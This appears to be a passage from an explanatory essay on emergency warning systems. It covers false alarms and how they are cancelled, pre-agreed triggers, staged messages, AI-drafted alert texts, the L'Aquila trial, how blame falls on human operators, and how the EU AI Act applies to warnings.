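So for half an hour after the agency cancelled the alert in its own system, many people were still sheltering because of it. Hawaii had a prepared text for an attack but none for a false alarm, and it had no plan for correcting one. Staff consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency before they sent the correction, although federal officials later said the state didn't need permission. Meanwhile, worried callers overwhelmed the agency's phone lines, and saturated mobile networks prevented key officials from reaching one another, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. In October 2026, Japan's weather agency took eight minutes to withdraw its false earthquake warning.

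After the false missile alert of January 2018, Hawaii began requiring two people to approve every test and live alert. A second person would probably have helped that day, because colleagues had understood that it was a drill. The rule would help less if both people saw the same false reading on the same screen.

However, if staff know that an alert came from a drill or a test file, any one of them should be able to withdraw it within seconds, without a second person's approval, using a text written in advance. Cancelling because a reading now looks doubtful is much riskier, since people will leave shelter. Once they have stopped work and gone inside, keeping them there a little longer is often less disruptive than sending them there was. In the earlier example, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a timely warning prevents a loss of 20. Suppose that another half-hour in shelter causes a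 loss of 0.25. If the shelter would still prevent the full loss, the official should keep the warning in force until the probability of the event falls below 0.25/20.25, or about 1.2 per cent. That is below the 4.8 per cent threshold for issuing it, so a reading that would not have justified the warning may still be enough reason to maintain it.

The wording of a cancellation matters too. *Are We Safe Yet?* (Walpole, Sutton and Olson, 2025) compared people who received a follow-up message after an emergency alert with people who received none. Agencies rarely send such follow-ups, but people who received them found the messages much easier to understand and act on, felt less fear and anger, and thought the agency more credible. Messages about how the danger had ended and what to do next did better on many of these measures than messages about the alert's status, so "you can leave shelter"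 is probably better than "the alert has been cancelled". The experiment measured reactions to messages, not what people do in an emergency.

### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a teenager even though school safety staff had quickly and correctly cancelled a firearm alert. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for firearms. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23.

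The Banner quotes a report on the incident by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image of the student's hand. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

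Fifteen people had received the original notification, ten of them in the police department. Anyone who missed the later text still had a convincing picture of a possible gunman. If each recipient had a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all 15 would notice it was 46 per cent. Sending the alert to fewer people would help, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive it. It would also help if the cancellation changed the original alert, so that anyone opening the link saw "cancelled" before the picture. The inspector general's recommendation that staff use the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the alert in the same format, was a step towards this.

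A software alert is poor grounds for sending police before someone has checked it. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required police. According to the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, this alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. That rating may describe only how much an object resembles a gun, and a principal who took it as the chance of a real threat would be badly misled.

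*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims. According to the complaint, Omnilert's staff had approved the image before forwarding it, so the alert passed one human check and failed a second before a third person took it forward. Under the official procedure, the school safety office had the power to cancel, but in practice anyone with the picture and a police contact could restart the response.

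### What reviews of whole warning systems can tell us

Agencies have many ways to divide these powers better, but little research tests them directly. In November 2026 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, published a systematic review of early warning systems for extreme weather and climate hazards. White's short answer in *Do early warning systems work?* is "It depends", and he notes that only 111 of the roughly 25,000 studies the researchers started with met their criteria.

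Countries with more comprehensive warning systems have nearly six times lower disaster mortality than those with limited ones, according to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). Such countries may also have stronger buildings, better roads and more hospitals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to warnings. Even a sound estimate of a complete system's effect would not show whether an official's approval had helped or hindered it. The evidence for particular designs comes mostly from individual cases and laboratory work.

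### Triggers agreed in advance

An agency can decide before the season starts that a given reading will lead to a given warning. The official on duty, or software, then only has to confirm that the reading has occurred. This lets the agency debate costs, law and wording when nobody is in danger.

A rule based on the flow in the Poyo ravine could have triggered an alert during the long gap between the two emails in 2024. But it might also have triggered one at midday, when the ravine first overflowed, and some people might then have relaxed as the water fell.

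A trigger can fail when the reading it uses is poor, which is why Valencia's red-warning rule failed in September 2026. Adding a second trigger, such as a river gauge, causes more false alarms. Officials also need permission to warn when readings are below the trigger level, or they can use a rule meant to speed up warnings as an excuse to wait.

### Sending by default when nobody answers

Buildings in the United States already use fire alarms that sound unless a person stops them. The national fire alarm code, NFPA 72, calls this a positive alarm sequence. When a detector goes off, trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal and then up to three minutes to investigate. If nobody acknowledges it, or nobody resets the system in time, the alarm sounds. It also sounds at once if a second detector goes off.

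If an official does not respond to an automated alarm, the system should do what the official would do with the automated reading alone. It should send the warning if that reading puts the probability of the hazard above the warning threshold, and otherwise hold it. For example, an unanswered missile alert based on a single sensor should probably not go out to the public.

The delay shortens the lead time even when nobody is at the desk. Staff may also check less carefully if they know the warning will go out anyway. No public warning service seems to have published a trial comparing this arrangement with ordinary approval, so the case for it rests on the fire code's example and on the damage done when approvers were absent.

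### A second sensor of another kind

Independent sensor data helped American officers recognise the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false. But requiring two sensors to agree also makes a system miss more real events, which those cases could not show because there was no attack to miss. Suppose each of two independent flood sensors detects 90 per cent of floods and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 100. If a warning requires both, false alarms fall to one quiet day in 10,000, but the system detects only 81 per cent of floods. If either is enough, it detects 99 per cent and gives a false alarm on about one quiet day in 50.

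An agency can avoid choosing between those rules by sending a milder message when one sensor triggers and a full warning when both do. The two sensors must not share a power supply, a data link or a processing program, or one fault can trigger both.

### Staged messages

Sending a milder message first gives people time to prepare while officials look for more evidence. A family can charge a phone and move the car before anyone knows whether the river will flood. The early message also causes less disruption than a full alarm if the river stays low.

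People may take a low first estimate as reassurance and miss the later correction, as happened on the Iwate coast in 2011. A first message should therefore tell people what to do if they hear nothing more. Near the source of a tsunami, there may be no time for a second message, so the first should tell people to leave.

### Prepared texts

Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, told a committee of the US Congress that social scientists have studied warning messages for more than 70 years. These researchers usually advise that a message state its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what people should do. An agency can settle nearly all of this in advance and leave blanks for the details.

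In Hawaii's false alarm, the attack message was already written, so one person could frighten the whole state with a few clicks. The correction took 38 minutes because no text had been prepared for it. Each prepared alert should have a matching cancellation. Templates can also be too specific, like the draft about the dam in Valencia. A general text telling people near any watercourse to go upstairs would have worked for both the dam and the ravine.

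### Texts written by AI

Emergency managers have reason to want help with writing, because many use jargon or leave out information they assume the public already has. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe many already do.

When Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a band of very strong winds, might threaten the coast. He published the graphic, which was meteorologically wrong and showed something no forecaster had predicted. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk to their county.

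AI summaries can introduce errors without any official being involved. CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to summarise emergency radio traffic, sent people in Longmont, Colorado, an alert about an apartment fire. The linked audio included no location and the city had no report of such a fire, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*.

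Readers may not notice such errors. In University of Texas research described by Texas Connect (2025), people often found AI-generated messages more credible than human-written ones, which helps when the facts are right but is dangerous when they are wrong. Credibility is the wrong thing to measure first, because the official approving the text may be as easily persuaded as the public. A fluent draft is easier to approve quickly, without the close reading needed to correct clumsy sentences.

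Developers can teach a model the conventions of warnings. For *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025), researchers built chains of events from descriptions of past crises and paired each event with a warning that followed experts' written guidelines. They added three poorer versions of each warning so that a model could learn the difference, and they tested models on unfamiliar kinds of crisis. Such training can teach a model to write "move to higher ground" instead of "relocate to an area of increased elevation", but it doesn't provide information about current conditions, such as whether a river is rising.

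The safest use of a model is probably to draft and translate hundreds of messages before the flood season, when experts have time to correct them. In an emergency, ordinary software could insert the place and time from the official's entries. If a model has to write during the event, the official should see those entries beside the draft and check each one against it. The time saved may be modest, since in Valencia most of the delay came before anyone ordered the alert.

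### Drills in which the machine fails

Most drills start with a correct alarm, so staff practise approving it. They don't practise rejecting a false one, coping with a frozen display or withdrawing an alert already sent. An exercise could give staff a false reading and require them to find independent evidence, send a correction and telephone everyone who might still be acting on the original alert.

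Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced software failures in training later checked more of the evidence behind the software's advice, though still not all of it. The experiment was small, but its setting was closer to a control room than those of most tests of remedies for over-reliance.

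Drills can cause false alarms. A drill started Hawaii's false alert, and in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live screens at NORAD. After the Hawaii alert, the FCC recommended that emergency workers stop saying "This is not a drill" during exercises, as WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported. Staff should practise on equipment that cannot send anything to the public, even though this makes drills slightly less realistic.

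### The L'Aquila trial

Officials deciding whether to warn the public also consider what may happen to themselves afterwards. The best-known prosecution followed the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months. A laboratory technician had alarmed people by claiming he could predict a large earthquake from radon gas, and on 31 March the national government's risk commission met in the city.

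Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, gave a television interview. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. The reasoning was wrong, since a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases well over 1,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 tremor. Relatives later testified that some of the dead usually went outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because of the reassurance.

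In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that the seven had assessed the earthquake risk superficially and reassured the public. Many researchers abroad protested that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, though that was not the charge. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

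Residents had their own rule for when to go outside, and De Bernardinis gave them a reason to drop it, in effect cancelling a warning that no official had issued. He could have said that a large earthquake remained unlikely but that nobody could rule it out, and that people in weak buildings had good reason to be careful. Ordering everyone out would have been much harder to justify. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined earthquake probabilities with costs and found that evacuation in such periods is rarely worthwhile. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and poorest ground.

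The acquittals usefully distinguished the people who assess a hazard from the person who tells the public what to do, but officials still have an incentive to protect themselves. If they expect prosecution for a missed event but not for a false alarm, they will warn too often. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany advised people to leave their homes for the night because of tremors, and no large earthquake followed. The verdict may have influenced them, although one cautious decision can't prove it. Officials who fear ridicule for a false alarm more than prosecution, as some in Valencia seem to have done, will warn too late. A rule that officials agreed and published beforehand offers some protection against both errors, because investigators can check whether they followed it instead of judging them by the outcome.

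### Blame without control

An official who approves a machine's warning may have little real control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

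Her cases show how this can happen but don't establish how often it does. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives some experimental support, and its title states the main finding. Participants judged invented car crashes, so the public might judge a late flood warning differently.

The argument clearly applies to an approver who sees only the data the machine used. If an agency dismissed such an official for approving a false alarm, the replacement would have the same information and be just as likely to make the same mistake.

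Some operators do have control. The Denver employee chose to sound the sirens without calling anyone, and no automated system prompted him to. Yet the city's statement that the sirens "functioned as designed" is incomplete, because the design let one person sound them without recording any confirmation. In Hawaii, the state dismissed the officer who sent the alert, but its own inquiry also blamed weak management controls and poor software design, as NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* describes. In Baltimore County, the inspector general could not verify that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because the district had no attendance records.

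A fair inquiry should establish what the person on duty could see, how long they had, whether they could stop the message and whether anyone had trained them to do so. If they lacked the information, time, means or training they needed, responsibility extends to those who bought the system, wrote the procedure or left the post understaffed. The person on duty still answers for carelessness, but extending responsibility in this way discourages agencies from adding an approval step mainly to shift blame from management.

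### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to give human overseers the means to control AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

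These duties address much of Elish's complaint, but they mainly guard against over-reliance on automation. The article has no comparable provision on under-reliance, although withholding a correct warning can kill more people than issuing a false one. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself, because an official may have only ten seconds and one screen to judge from.

Most public hazard warnings appear to fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not mention systems that warn the public of earthquakes, tsunamis, tornadoes or floods. One of the two closest entries covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and ambulances. An AI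 system that shuts a water main after an earthquake could be high-risk, and so could one that decides which flooded street gets a rescue boat first. A model that only estimates the flood for a public alert probably would not be. Missile warning is outside the Act when it serves exclusively military or national security purposes, and older warning software that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act's definition.

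The duties for the uses that Annex III does list do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.
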